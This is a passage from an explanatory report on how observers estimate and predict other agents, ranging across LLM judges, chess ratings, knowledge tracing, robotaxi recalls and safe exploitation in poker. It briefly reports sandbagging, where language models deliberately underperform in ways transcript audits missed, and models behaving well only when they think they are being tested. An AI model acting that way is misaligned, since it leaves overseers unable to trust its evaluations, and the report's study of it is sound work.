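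One of the study's examples suggests why comparison works better than rating. Two models correctly answered a physics question about the possible energies of a system. The weaker one recalled the result, calling it "classic", while the stronger one derived it. A judge gave both solutions six out of ten when rating them separately, but preferred the derivation when comparing them, whichever came first. The judge missed a slip in the derivation, which gave a sum of squares as 1 instead of 2, so it had apparently rewarded the attempt at a proof without checking that the proof was sound.

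The researchers then removed parts of the record to see what the judge relied on. Reasoning here means the working a model writes before its answer, and tool use means the commands it runs and the output it gets back. The table gives the squared error of pairwise judging. The figures for complete records differ slightly from the main results because this test used fewer tasks.

| Subject | Complete record | Without reasoning | Without tool use |
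|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.27 | 0.94 | no tools |
| Mathematics | 0.31 | 0.51 | no tools |
| Coding | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The increase in mathematics could be due to chance. In coding, tool use made up about half of the record, yet the judge did equally well without it. Removing the models' ordinary messages made no significant difference in any subject.

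An observer often cannot see the reasoning of another company's system. The researchers therefore tested six closed models on coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with their reasoning hidden. Pairwise judging still beat the baseline for all six, though its estimates would probably have been more accurate with the reasoning visible.

The results also depend on what counts as easy. Under the main definition, weaker models failed some of the easy tasks. With only tasks that every reference model and every target had solved, the error of pairwise judging rose from 19% of the baseline's to 49%. It was 19% in coding but 118% in science, where the judge did worse than the baseline. The stricter rule removes tasks on which good and bad solutions may be easiest to tell apart, and it also changes the set of hard tasks that defines ability. But it matches the situation of an observer of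 a saturated benchmark, where every agent succeeds at every task. The dispatcher could probably learn more from how a program did its twenty easy jobs than from the fact that it finished them, provided it also had the logs of other programs whose results on hard jobs it knew.

### When new models work differently

The researchers repeated the test on earlier models in mathematics and science. The table compares the squared errors of the baseline and of pairwise judging.

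| Targets released in | Mathematics: baseline | Mathematics: judging | Science: baseline | Science: judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.65 | 0.11 |
| Late 2024 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Early 2025 | 3.41 | 3.97 | 1.16 | 0.65 |
| Late 2025 | 2.23 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Early 2026 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Judging failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten cases. In two of those, its error equaled the baseline's, presumably because the method falls back on the baseline when the judge's choices between reference models do not track the models' ability. In the other two it did worse, and one of these was the most recent mathematics test, so the problem was not confined to old and weak judges. Judging looks more dependable in coding and cybersecurity, but the researchers could test those in only two periods.

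The worst failure came in early 2025 with the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Of the eight targets in mathematics, three were of the older kind, and the judge estimated their abilities well, with a squared error of 0.24. The other five were reasoning models, and the judge underestimated all of them by between 2.1 and 3.0 units, with a squared error of 6.20. An observer that underestimates a target by 2.5 units will give it an 8% chance on a task where its real chance is 50%.

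The judge and the reference models all dated from late 2024, and none of them produced long reasoning as the new models did. Hiding the reasoning from the judge cut the error to 3.37, so the unfamiliar text explains at most part of the failure. By the study's overall estimates, the new models were also 0.8 to 1.5 units above the strongest reference model in ability, while the three older-style targets were at most 0.2 above it. This larger gap may have contributed to the failure, although in late 2025 the judge coped with a target almost 0.9 units above its references. Estimates from simple features were far worse than the judge's, with a squared error of 578, probably because they were extrapolated from reference models without such long reasoning.

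A longer record would not necessarily have helped. In mathematics in early 2026, the estimates got worse as the judge saw more tasks, which suggests that it kept making the same mistake. Newer reference models do help. For science targets from early 2026, the squared error was 0.25 with references from the previous half-year, 0.47 with references from early 2025, and 10.39 with references from 2023. The judge was about as inaccurate for models two periods older than the references as for models two periods newer, so the size of the time gap seemed to matter more than its direction.

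### Judging an abler agent

An observer may have to judge an agent that is better than itself at the task. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, states that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. Anyone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves.

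Someone who can't predict Deep Blue's next move can still predict that it will win. As an observer becomes more confident of a program's strength, they become more sure that it will win but less sure of its next move. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, extends the point to agents with unknown aims. Someone who found a very well-designed alien machine might infer that its builders were superhumanly intelligent without knowing what the machine was for.

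A person with enough paper could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by doing all its calculations by hand, but that person would be running the program. Arbital's claim is only about prediction without a machine's help, which is how an observer with limited time and no copy of the target has to predict.

An observer can know that an agent is stronger without knowing how much stronger. Manheim notes that a grandmaster playing against chess programs might be unable to tell a slightly superhuman one from a vastly superhuman one. People can rank the programs because the programs play one another. Medicine has no such contest, and a doctor might mistakenly reject a treatment proposed by an AI because the AI knew more than the doctor did.

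*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* reports more encouraging results. The error of pairwise judging did not grow significantly in any of the four subjects as targets became more capable than the strongest reference model, while the errors of all the other methods grew. The judge was one of the reference models, so it was assessing targets more capable than itself. It only had to recognise better work on tasks it could also do, not predict what the targets would do on hard tasks.

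However, in the two main periods, no target was as much as one unit above the strongest reference model by the study's overall estimates. The judge also depended on having strong models for comparison, since its accuracy fell much more when the researchers removed the strongest references than when they removed the weakest. These results do not establish that a judge could place a target five units above anything it had seen.

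### Different knowledge behind the same answers

Designers of teaching software have long tried to infer what students know from the exercises they get right. A common method, *knowledge tracing*, assumes that a student either knows a skill or does not. It uses four probabilities: that the student knows the skill at the start, that practice teaches it to a student who lacks it, that a student who lacks it guesses correctly, and that a student who knows it slips. If k is the current probability that the student knows the skill, the probability of a right answer is

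k(1 − slip) + (1 − k) guess.

*Identifiability* (Beck and Chang, 2007) gives three sets of values that predict nearly the same share of right answers at every stage of practice. The last two rows of the table follow from the others.

| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the skill at the start | 56% | 36% | 1% |
| Learns it from one practice | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Guesses correctly without it | 0% | 30% | 53% |
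| Slips despite knowing it | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| First answer right | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Second answer right, if the first was | 95% | 74% | 58% |

In the first set, most students know the skill from the start, while in the third, hardly any do. Beck and Chang report that a teaching program would predict mastery after 24 rounds of practice using the first set and after 32 using the third. They concluded that even a large amount of performance data is not enough to determine what students know.

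Doroudi and Brunskill (2017) disagreed in *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, showing that, under mild conditions, the data do determine all four probabilities. The last row of the table helps explain how both results can hold. The three sets give the same average performance at each stage, but different chances that a student who gets one answer right will get the next one right. In the first set nobody guesses correctly, so a student who gets the first answer right must know the skill, whereas in the third set that answer was probably a guess. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* reaches a compatible conclusion, that the model's solution has only three parameters, which explains why an average curve cannot determine all four probabilities. An observer that keeps each target's results in order can therefore learn things that an average score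 does not show.

Absurd estimates still occur in practice. Beck and Chang analyzed records of 360 children reading aloud to a computer, treating each of 3,532 English words as a separate skill. With the standard method, they estimated that an average child would need 22,313 encounters with the word "twist" to master it. When they added assumptions about how children usually learn, the estimate fell to 15. Yet the two versions predicted other children's answers almost equally well, scoring 0.614 and 0.620 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Doroudi and Brunskill think such estimates may arise because students learn in ways the model does not allow for. In that case, good predictions of the next answer are weak evidence that the model is right about what the student knows.

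### Chess ratings from moves

Chess offers unusually good conditions for judging ability. The standard Elo system predicts a player's score against an opponent with the formula

1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating)/400)).

The Elo rating system uses the same curve as item response theory, with the opponent's rating as the difficulty and about 174 rating points to one unit of ability. Elo uses only the results of games, so its ratings are slow to reflect a player's improvement. A game has one result but dozens of moves, each of which gives a little evidence of the player's ability.

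Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, judged players by their moves alone. They used a chess program to measure how much worse each legal move in a position was than the best one. They then described each player with two numbers. *Sensitivity* measures how well the player distinguishes slightly worse moves from the best one, and *consistency* measures how reliably the player avoids moves they can see are inferior. The method allows for the difficulty of each choice. If five moves are equally good, even an excellent player will pick the program's favourite only about a fifth of the time.

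Regan and Haworth fitted these numbers to games between players rated from 1600 to 2700, using at least 5,000 positions for each rating level. The numbers changed smoothly with rating. For players with the same rating, they changed little between the 1970s and the 2000s, which is evidence against the common belief that chess ratings have inflated.

More recent methods need much less play. Kuboki, Ogawa and colleagues (2025), in *Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games*, sorted chess players into eight groups, each 200 rating points wide. From one game, their system picked the right group 32% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and came within one group 79% of the time. From 20 games, it picked the right group 86% of the time. Those 20 games were sampled at random from the group rather than taken from one player, so a single player with an unusual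 style might be harder to place.

The system drew part of its evidence from programs that imitate players of different strengths, by checking how likely each program was to make the player's moves. The chess programs imitated players rated no higher than 1999, but they helped to sort players rated as high as 2599. In Go, imitators of much weaker players separated the top two ranks better than imitators of strong players did, because the best players make moves that weak players would rarely choose. A weak observer may be able to measure how far an agent's choices depart from its own, even though it could not have predicted them. But bad moves can be surprising too, so the system had to learn from labelled games which departures indicate strength.

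A system that estimates ability well on average can still misjudge exceptional players. Omori and Tadepalli (2024), in *Chess Rating Estimation from Moves and Clock Times Using a CNN-LSTM*, trained a neural network on about a million online games to estimate both players' ratings from one game. Its average error was 182 points, compared with 346 for always guessing the average rating. Without clock times, the network's error rose to 239. In one fast game between players rated 2922 and 3163, it estimated both at about 1460, close to the average of 1514. Omori and Tadepalli note that such strong players are rare in the data. The network treated exceptional agents as ordinary ones, which is roughly the same mistake the judge made when it first encountered reasoning models.

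Single moves are also noisy evidence of skill, so the system in *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (Zhou, Fu and Yang, 2026) adds up the evidence from successive moves and adjusts a rating only when the total crosses a threshold. It also limits how far the adjusted rating can drift from the ordinary Elo rating. In tests, it followed changes in skill faster than Elo did.

Few observers of AI systems have the advantages of chess researchers, who have millions of games by players of known strength, programs that evaluate moves better than any person can, and later results that show when a rating was wrong. Every chess game also has the same rules, whereas the dispatcher's hard job may need skills that the easy ones didn't. And chess players normally want to win, while an AI system might have a reason to look weaker than it is. In an audit of language models, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*,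 Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that reading transcripts did not reliably expose deliberate underperformance.

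## Evidence from driverless cars in service

A driverless car has an easier task than an auditor looking for hidden ability in a language model. It has to predict where the people and vehicles around it will be in the next few seconds, and hardly any of them are trying to fool it. But it has to make these predictions constantly, on public roads, where a mistake can injure someone. It makes them almost entirely by watching. At most, it can intervene slightly, by edging forward at a junction to see whether another driver gives way.

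### From tracks to forecasts

The car's cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) scan the surroundings many times a second. Software groups the readings into objects, labels each one by type, such as pedestrian or bus, and matches it with the same object in earlier scans. The matched readings form a *track*, a short history of the object's position, speed and direction. A forecasting program, usually a neural network trained on recorded traffic, uses the tracks and a map to predict several possible paths for each road user over the next few seconds, each with a probability.

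Suppose a cyclist approaching a junction is 70% likely to ride straight on and 30% likely to turn across the car's lane. The *planner*, the software that chooses the car's path, has to allow for both possibilities, because the average of the two paths is a diagonal that no cyclist would ride, and the likelier path alone leaves out a turn that happens three times in ten. The planner might slow the car enough that it can stop if the cyclist turns. A fraction of a second later the car has new observations and repeats the process, so it can often correct a wrong forecast before the error matters.

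### One pickup, two collisions

Companies in the United States that find a safety defect in their vehicles file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), filed by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, describes two collisions in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was driving straight along the shared turn lane in the middle of the road, pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup hung at an angle and stuck out into the next lane, where a Waymo car was approaching from behind. The car's software wrongly predicted how the pickup would move, and the front left of the car hit it.

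The tow truck kept going. A few minutes later another Waymo car came up behind the same pickup, still at its odd angle, and hit it too. Both collisions were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

A towed vehicle normally follows in line behind the truck, but this pickup never did because the wheels on its rearmost axle were turned. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the wrong forecast to this "persistent orientation mismatch" but does not give the predicted path. Presumably the software predicted that the pickup would swing in behind the truck and out of the car's way. If so, for as long as the pickup stayed at its angle, its motion differed from the forecast. A check like Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test of a single hypothesis might then have caught the error, but the car would still have needed a better forecast or a rule for driving without one.

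The two Waymo cars that met the pickup a few minutes apart ran the same software and made the same mistake. With two human drivers, one might have spotted what the other missed. Waymo began sending out a correction nine days later, and by 12 January 2024 it had updated all 444 affected vehicles.

### A bus with a hidden front

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), from Cruise, then General Motors' driverless-car company, describes a collision in San Francisco on 23 March 2023. An articulated bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint, pulled out of a stop in front of a Cruise car. The car detected both sections at first, but as the bus moved into the lane, the rear section hid the front one. The bus then slowed down. The slowing rear section was in view, but the software assumed that the hidden front was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it. The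 car braked too late and ran into the bus at about 10 mph, according to The Robot Report.

Autoblog (2023) quotes Cruise's explanation that the car had seen the front section of the bus and recognised that the bus could bend, so it predicted that the sections would move together. The recognition was correct, but it contributed to the error. A simpler program that treated the rear section as an ordinary vehicle might have braked in time. Cruise's software gave too much weight to its prediction about the front section, which it could no longer see, and too little to the visible rear section. Cruise updated all its vehicles within two days.

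### Misjudged intentions

On 8 April 2025, a robotaxi run by Zoox, Amazon's driverless-car company, collided with a car in Las Vegas. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) explains that when a car edged out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stopped, the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would keep coming, and plan the robotaxi's path accordingly. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the robotaxi slowed and steered to the right, expecting the car to pull out, but the other driver had stopped to give way. The robotaxi had to predict the actions of a driver whose choice depended partly on what the robotaxi seemed about to do.

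A single collision cannot show that a forecast was too confident, since an event with a 2% probability should happen about once in 50 times. Zoox also relied on simulation and analysis, which indicated that the problem arose only above 40 mph. It had updated all its vehicles on public roads by 17 April. Overconfidence matters because it affects how the car plans. With a 60–40 forecast, a planner has good reason to leave itself a way out in case the other car stops, but it has much less reason to do so with a forecast close to 100%.

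An error that began later in 2025 had more to do with another road user's intentions. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. Waymo's cars do so, but Waymo also designed them to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted the intentions of others. Some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus then wrongly concluded that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on.

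Waymo knew of 12 citations but no collisions from this behaviour. It sent an update to all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The main change it describes is that the cars no longer prioritise getting out of the way over staying put for a school bus. A car with the new software could still misjudge what the bus driver wanted, but the mistake should no longer make it drive on.

It is unclear how well the update worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA is reviewing it because most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished installing it. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is looking into incidents in Austin from January 2026 and has yet to determine their cause, so the later violations may have nothing to do with misread intentions.

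A 2026 case resembles the Cruise collision. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes a crash in which a Waymo car followed a police officer's directions, then had its view of the officer briefly blocked. Waymo has not publicly explained what the car inferred while the officer was out of sight. The company finished updating its software on 6 November and filed a recall. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the recall at 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet.

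Other recalls that year had different causes. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that slowed for flooded lanes but did not stop, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns cars that drove into freeway construction zones. In November 2026 a Waymo car also tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic on a California freeway. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, treats this as a failure to understand how people behave. That may be right, but the state's regulator said it barred the cars from freeways because they kept entering construction zones.

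### The safety record

These failures are rare compared with the distance the cars drive. Waymo's own analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco area. It compares the number of crashes its cars were in, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas at the average human rate. Waymo found 841 fewer injury crashes, a reduction of 82%.

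Those two figures imply that human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes and that Waymo's cars had about 185, or one every 1.5 million miles. Waymo has an interest in the result, and its estimate of the human rate could be too high. But even if the true human rate were half the estimate, the cars would have had 64% fewer injury crashes.

Waymo reports a 95% reduction in crashes that caused serious injury or death, or 55 fewer crashes. That implies about three such crashes, against 58 for human drivers. With so few crashes, and allowing for chance, the real reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, even if the human figure is exactly right.

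A driverless car could have fewer crashes than human drivers even if it were worse at predicting what a pedestrian will do, because it never drinks, gets tired or looks at a phone, and it watches in all directions at once. The 82% therefore doesn't measure how well the cars judge other people's behavior.

A crash can also happen without a wrong inference. In December 2024, Waymo reported that one of its cars was waiting at a red light in Los Angeles when an oncoming SUV ran the light, hit another car and then hit the Waymo. A crash like that counts in the totals if it injures someone, even though the Waymo car did nothing wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, and the child had minor injuries. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough given that children were likely to be nearby. The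 car may have had little chance to misread the child's movements, since the SUV was in the way.

Insurance claims come closer to measuring fault. A study that NBC Bay Area reported in 2024 found about 90% fewer claims for property damage and injuries over 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving. Waymo's head of risk and insurance called claims a very good but not perfect measure, because insurers pay them for many reasons besides responsibility. A driver can also predict everything correctly and still be at fault for braking badly.

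Crash totals also leave out wrong forecasts that do no damage, which are probably the great majority. A company that relies on crashes to find errors will be slow to notice those that happen to cause no harm. The school-bus error caused no known collisions, and Waymo began the update about six weeks after the first incident it identified. When errors did cause collisions, Zoox, Cruise and Waymo all began correcting them within nine days.

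Even if misreading other road users had caused all of the roughly 185 injury crashes involving Waymo cars, such errors would have led to an injury crash at most once every 1.5 million miles. This rate excludes any crash that a Waymo car provoked without being in it.

Driving on this scale also exposes errors that few people would think to test for. A fleet has to drive about 30 million miles to have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once every 10 million miles. A researcher choosing road users for a simulation, as others chose the agents in game experiments, would probably not have thought to include a backwards pickup with its wheels turned.

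However, the record covers many versions of the software. Waymo's school-bus error appeared only after the company changed its forecasting method, and Cruise had introduced the flaw behind the bus collision ten weeks before the crash. Millions of safe miles with an earlier version would not have revealed either problem. Changing an observer makes its past accuracy weaker evidence, even if the traffic stays the same.

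### From movement to capability

Driverless cars can forecast movement well partly because they get so much feedback. Every recording of traffic shows where each road user went next, so engineers can check millions of forecasts without waiting for a crash. The dispatcher gets no such feedback about a program that never attempts a hard job. Most people on the road also follow roughly the same rules and want to avoid a collision, which makes them easier to predict than a rival who gains by being unpredictable.

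Forecasting the next few seconds rarely requires information about how capable a road user is. The forecast has to allow for what the road user could do, but physics limits the possibilities. A pedestrian whose top speed is five metres a second can move at most ten metres in two seconds, whatever they intend. A parked van might pull out even if the car's sensors have only recorded it standing still. The car's software can allow for this because it has data on many other vans, whereas an observer judging a new kind of AI system may have no comparable data.

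## Acting on a judgement that may be wrong

An observer may have to act before it knows enough about its target. It then needs a policy that does well if its judgement is right and not too badly if it is wrong.

Rock, paper, scissors is a simple case. The winner of each round takes a point from the loser. An observer has seen a target play rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper would earn an average of 0.25 points a round, because it beats rock in half the rounds and loses to scissors in a quarter. But the target may have been baiting the observer and may now switch to always playing scissors, and paper would then lose a point a round. If the chance of a switch is q, paper earns 0.25(1 − q) − q on average, which is positive only if q is below 20%.

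The observer cannot learn q from the record, because a baiter and a target that simply likes rock would both have produced it. The observer can safely play each move a third of the time, which averages zero whatever the target does. The target then loses nothing on average by baiting, since each of its moves also averages zero.

A check like Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's would soon detect the switch, but not soon enough to prevent a loss. An unchanged target would play scissors four times in a row only once in 256 tries, so four in a row is good evidence of a switch. By then an agent playing paper has lost four points, which would take 16 rounds of successful exploitation to earn.

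### Hedging against the model

The observer could also play paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third. This gains 0.17 a round if the target still favours rock, and loses at most 0.33 a round whatever the target does. That is two-thirds of the gain from always playing paper, with a third of the maximum loss, and it comes out ahead on average as long as the chance of a switch is below one third. Alternating between paper and the safe policy is a worse hedge, because the observer would have to risk losing 0.67 a round to gain the same 0.17.

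Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, introduced a general way to find such hedges, the *restricted Nash response*. The observer imagines an opponent that follows its model m of the target with probability p and otherwise does whatever hurts the observer most. It then picks the policy x that maximises

p u(x, m) + (1 − p) min_y u(x, y),

where u(x, y) is the average payoff of x against policy y. When p is 0 the result is an equilibrium policy, and when p is 1 it is a best response to the model. In the example, the formula selects the safe policy if p is below 2/3, the paper-and-rock hedge if p is between 2/3 and 8/9, and paper alone above that.

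A policy's *exploitability* is how far its worst result falls below what the player could have guaranteed. Johanson and colleagues proved that no policy with equal or lower exploitability earns more against the modelled target than the policy the formula selects. Such a policy would score higher on the formula's first term and at least as high on its second, so the formula would have selected it instead.

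They tested the method on programs that play two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. For each target, they computed a best response and a restricted Nash response with an exploitability of about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who always folds loses 750 in these units, which the table also uses. Each cell gives the winnings against the target, then the average winnings against seven other programs, which was calculated from the reported results.

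| Target | Near-equilibrium program | Restricted Nash response | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 / 59 | 85 / 37 | 137 / −167 |
| A80 | 41 / 58 | 293 / 11 | 1,048 / −318 |
| A60 | 93 / 51 | 582 / 7 | 2,170 / −472 |

The best responses won the most against their intended opponent but lost heavily to the others. The restricted responses won less against the intended opponent but still came out slightly ahead against the rest. The near-equilibrium program was the safest, but it played so cautiously that it missed out on more than 2,000 a hand against an opponent as weak as A60.

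Hedged responses also worked against unfamiliar opponents. Johanson and colleagues gave a program four restricted responses and let it choose among them based on its results during a match. Against two programs it had no model of, it won more than the near-equilibrium program did. A version that chose among four best responses did poorly against the same two programs.

### Risking only what the target has given away

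Another approach is for the observer to risk only what it has already gained from the target's mistakes. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) showed that an observer can sometimes exploit a target this way without endangering the result it could have guaranteed. According to Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that this was impossible.

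The observer starts with an equilibrium policy and an allowance k of zero. After each round it replaces k with

k + u(x, a) − v,

where x is the policy it used, a is the target's actual move and v is the average payoff it can guarantee. The formula ignores luck in the observer's own random choices, so a lucky win does not raise the allowance. In one version of the method, the observer switches to a best response whenever that response's exploitability is no greater than k. In poker, where the opponent's full plan stays hidden, the calculation assumes that the opponent would have played the unseen parts as well as possible.

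Suppose rock, paper, scissors had a fourth move, "pass", that loses a point to any of the others. If the target passes once, k rises to 1 and the observer can risk playing paper for one round. If the target then plays scissors, k falls back to zero and the observer returns to the safe policy, having lost only the point it gained when the target passed.

In the ordinary game, the target cannot make a mistake against the safe policy, because every move averages zero. The allowance therefore stays at zero, and the observer never exploits even a target that always plays rock. *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004) describes an earlier method that adds a small extra allowance each round, which shrinks over time. This lets the observer start exploiting the target, but the method guarantees safety only in the long run.

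Ganzfried and Sandholm's method needs an exact equilibrium policy, which nobody can compute for the largest poker games. Jeary and Turrini therefore measure losses against the worst case of whatever policy the observer starts with. This makes the method usable in larger games, but the guarantee is weak if the starting policy has a poor worst case.

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, combine hedging with a fixed limit on losses. Their program treats an opponent's habit as real only when the evidence clearly distinguishes it from equilibrium play, and then assumes the smallest deviation that fits the evidence. It computes restricted responses for several values of p and works out the most any opponent could win against each. It plays a response only if that amount is within the limit, such as 0.15 chips per hand. This check does not use the model of the opponent,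 so a wrong model can lower the program's winnings but cannot push its average loss over the limit.

In Leduc hold'em, a very small form of poker, the program earned 0.209 chips per hand against 24 flawed opponents. A player who knew each opponent's policy exactly would have earned 1.169, so the program's caution lost it about four-fifths of the possible gain. But an opponent that baited the program and then punished it won only 0.009 chips per hand, compared with 1.25 against the same program without a budget.

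Part of the shortfall came from slow learning. The program needs about a thousand observations to establish that an opponent takes some action 28% of the time rather than 10%, but 800 hands provide only tens of observations for each kind of situation. Twelve opponents had flaws spread thinly over many decisions, and the program began exploiting one of them within 800 hands and seven within 5,000.

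Exact worst-case calculations are practical only in small games. For larger games, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, look for a compromise between safety and exploitation during play. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) objects that the resulting policies may not always be safe or increase profits. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a poker program against a varied pool of weak opponents. It learned to exploit both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of weak opponent without doing worse against equilibrium players. But equilibrium players do not set traps, so this result does not bound how much an opponent that sets them could win.

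A program can also play well without modelling its individual opponents. In 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player Texas hold'em this way. It learned a general strategy through self-play and refined its choices during games by searching ahead. Pluribus probably won less from weak players than a program that adapted to them could have. But opponents would have gained nothing by faking a habit for it to exploit, because it did not adapt to how a particular person had played.

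### Deciding with a range instead of a probability

To choose a value for p, the observer needs some idea of how much to trust its model. If it has only a range of possibilities, such as Bellot and colleagues' bounds on what a target prefers, it can still use either of two general decision rules. *Maximin* picks the option with the best worst case. *Minimax regret* measures how far each option falls short of the best one under each possibility, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The economist Charles Manski has applied both rules to choices such as medical treatment, where data may give only a range for how well each treatment works.

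Suppose the dispatcher from the start of the report gains 1 when a hard job succeeds, loses 0.5 when it fails, and gets 0 for turning it away. A strong program succeeds at 60% of hard jobs, for an average gain of 0.4 per job. A weak one succeeds at 5%, for an average loss of 0.425. The table compares the two rules with simply trusting the 70% estimate that the program is strong.

| Rule | Share of hard jobs handed over | Average payoff if the program is strong | Average payoff if it is weak |
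|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the estimate | 100% | 0.40 | −0.43 |
| Minimax regret | 48% | 0.19 | −0.21 |
| Maximin | 0% | 0 | 0 |

If the program is strong, maximin gives up 0.4 on every job, and the dispatcher never finds out that the program is strong. Minimax regret gives up about half as much, and the dispatcher soon learns from the results which kind of program it has. The weakness of both rules is that they ignore probabilities, so they would lead to the same choices even if the program were 99% likely to be strong.

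Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, propose an agent that assumes the worst only among the likelier possibilities. It ranks its world models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover more than a fraction β of its belief. It then follows the policy π that achieves

max_π min_ν V_ν(π),

where ν ranges over the models it has kept and V_ν(π) is the long-run reward that model ν predicts for π.

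With β at 95%, a dispatcher that thinks the program is 70% likely to be strong keeps both possibilities and turns away hard jobs, just as maximin would. If it saw the program succeed at one hard job, its estimate would rise to about 96%, and it would drop the other possibility and hand over every job. The dispatcher can therefore go from refusing all risk to ignoring a 4% risk after one observation, so the choice of β matters a great deal.

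A pessimistic agent avoids trying new things, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a person or a program already known to be safe. The agent defers to the mentor when the mentor seems likely enough to do much better. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it defers falls to zero. They also proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with a probability as high as the designer likes, never be the first to cause an event of a given class. The designer does not have to list the dangerous events in advance.

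These results assume that the true world is among the agent's models, and the ideal agent would need far too much computation to be built. When the target is harmless, the agent takes up the mentor's time unnecessarily, and it may do no better than the mentor when bolder behaviour would have earned more. Cohen and Hutter also cite a 2003 experiment by Gaskett in which a more extreme form of pessimism did more harm than good.

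### What a probe can add

An observer that can intervene a little can test an agent instead of only hedging. Suppose the dispatcher loses as much on a failed hard job as it earns on a successful one. With a 43% chance of success, handing over a hard job loses an average of 0.14 times that amount, so a single job is not worth the risk. But a success would raise the forecast for the next hard job to 58%, giving that job an expected gain of 0.16 times the amount. Trying the program once is therefore worthwhile if at least two more hard jobs will follow.

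Probes are most useful when watching for longer would not help. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (Guo, 2026) describes two poker players who fold equally often but with different cards. One mostly folds weak hands, and the other folds strong hands more often. A fold ends the hand and keeps the cards hidden, so if the observer's usual policy rarely takes these hands to a showdown, watching more hands mainly improves its estimate of the folding rate the two players share.

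The observer can instead play on to a showdown, where the opponent has to reveal any hand it did not fold. Since the observer knows how often the opponent should receive each hand, it can work out by subtraction which hands the opponent folds. Guo's program does this only with policies whose worst-case loss stays within a set allowance. When the usual policy never reaches the informative situation, halving a small allowance doubles the number of hands the observer must play.

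In one test, the best result the program could guarantee from the public record alone was a loss of 0.065 chips per hand. After a million hands that included probes, it could guarantee a gain of 0.655 chips per hand against any opponent that fitted its data. It detected the unusual player in all 30 runs and raised no false alarms in 30 runs with an ordinary player.

Johanson and colleagues also found that how much they could learn about a target depended on its opponent. They built their best models by having the target play a program that called or raised at random, which led the target into a wide range of situations. They needed considerably more hands when the target played against itself or a near-equilibrium program. An observer that can only watch may learn more from a target's games with erratic opponents than with good ones.

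Probing can itself cause losses. One of the programs that Li and Huang used for comparison tested suspected weaknesses in a tenth of its hands, and exploited them only once the tests had made money. It lost to three of the 24 opponents because it kept losing money on tests that were never conclusive. In other settings, probing may harm someone else, such as the customer whose hard job fails.

A probe can also change what it is meant to measure. A driverless car that edges forward at a junction learns how the other driver responds to a nudge, which may differ from what the driver would have done without it. Guo's method of working out which hands an opponent folds assumes that the opponent does not react to the probes, although the limit on losses holds even if the opponent reacts. A target that notices a probe also learns what the observer suspects. It can then behave well whenever it thinks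 it is being tested, as some language models already do.

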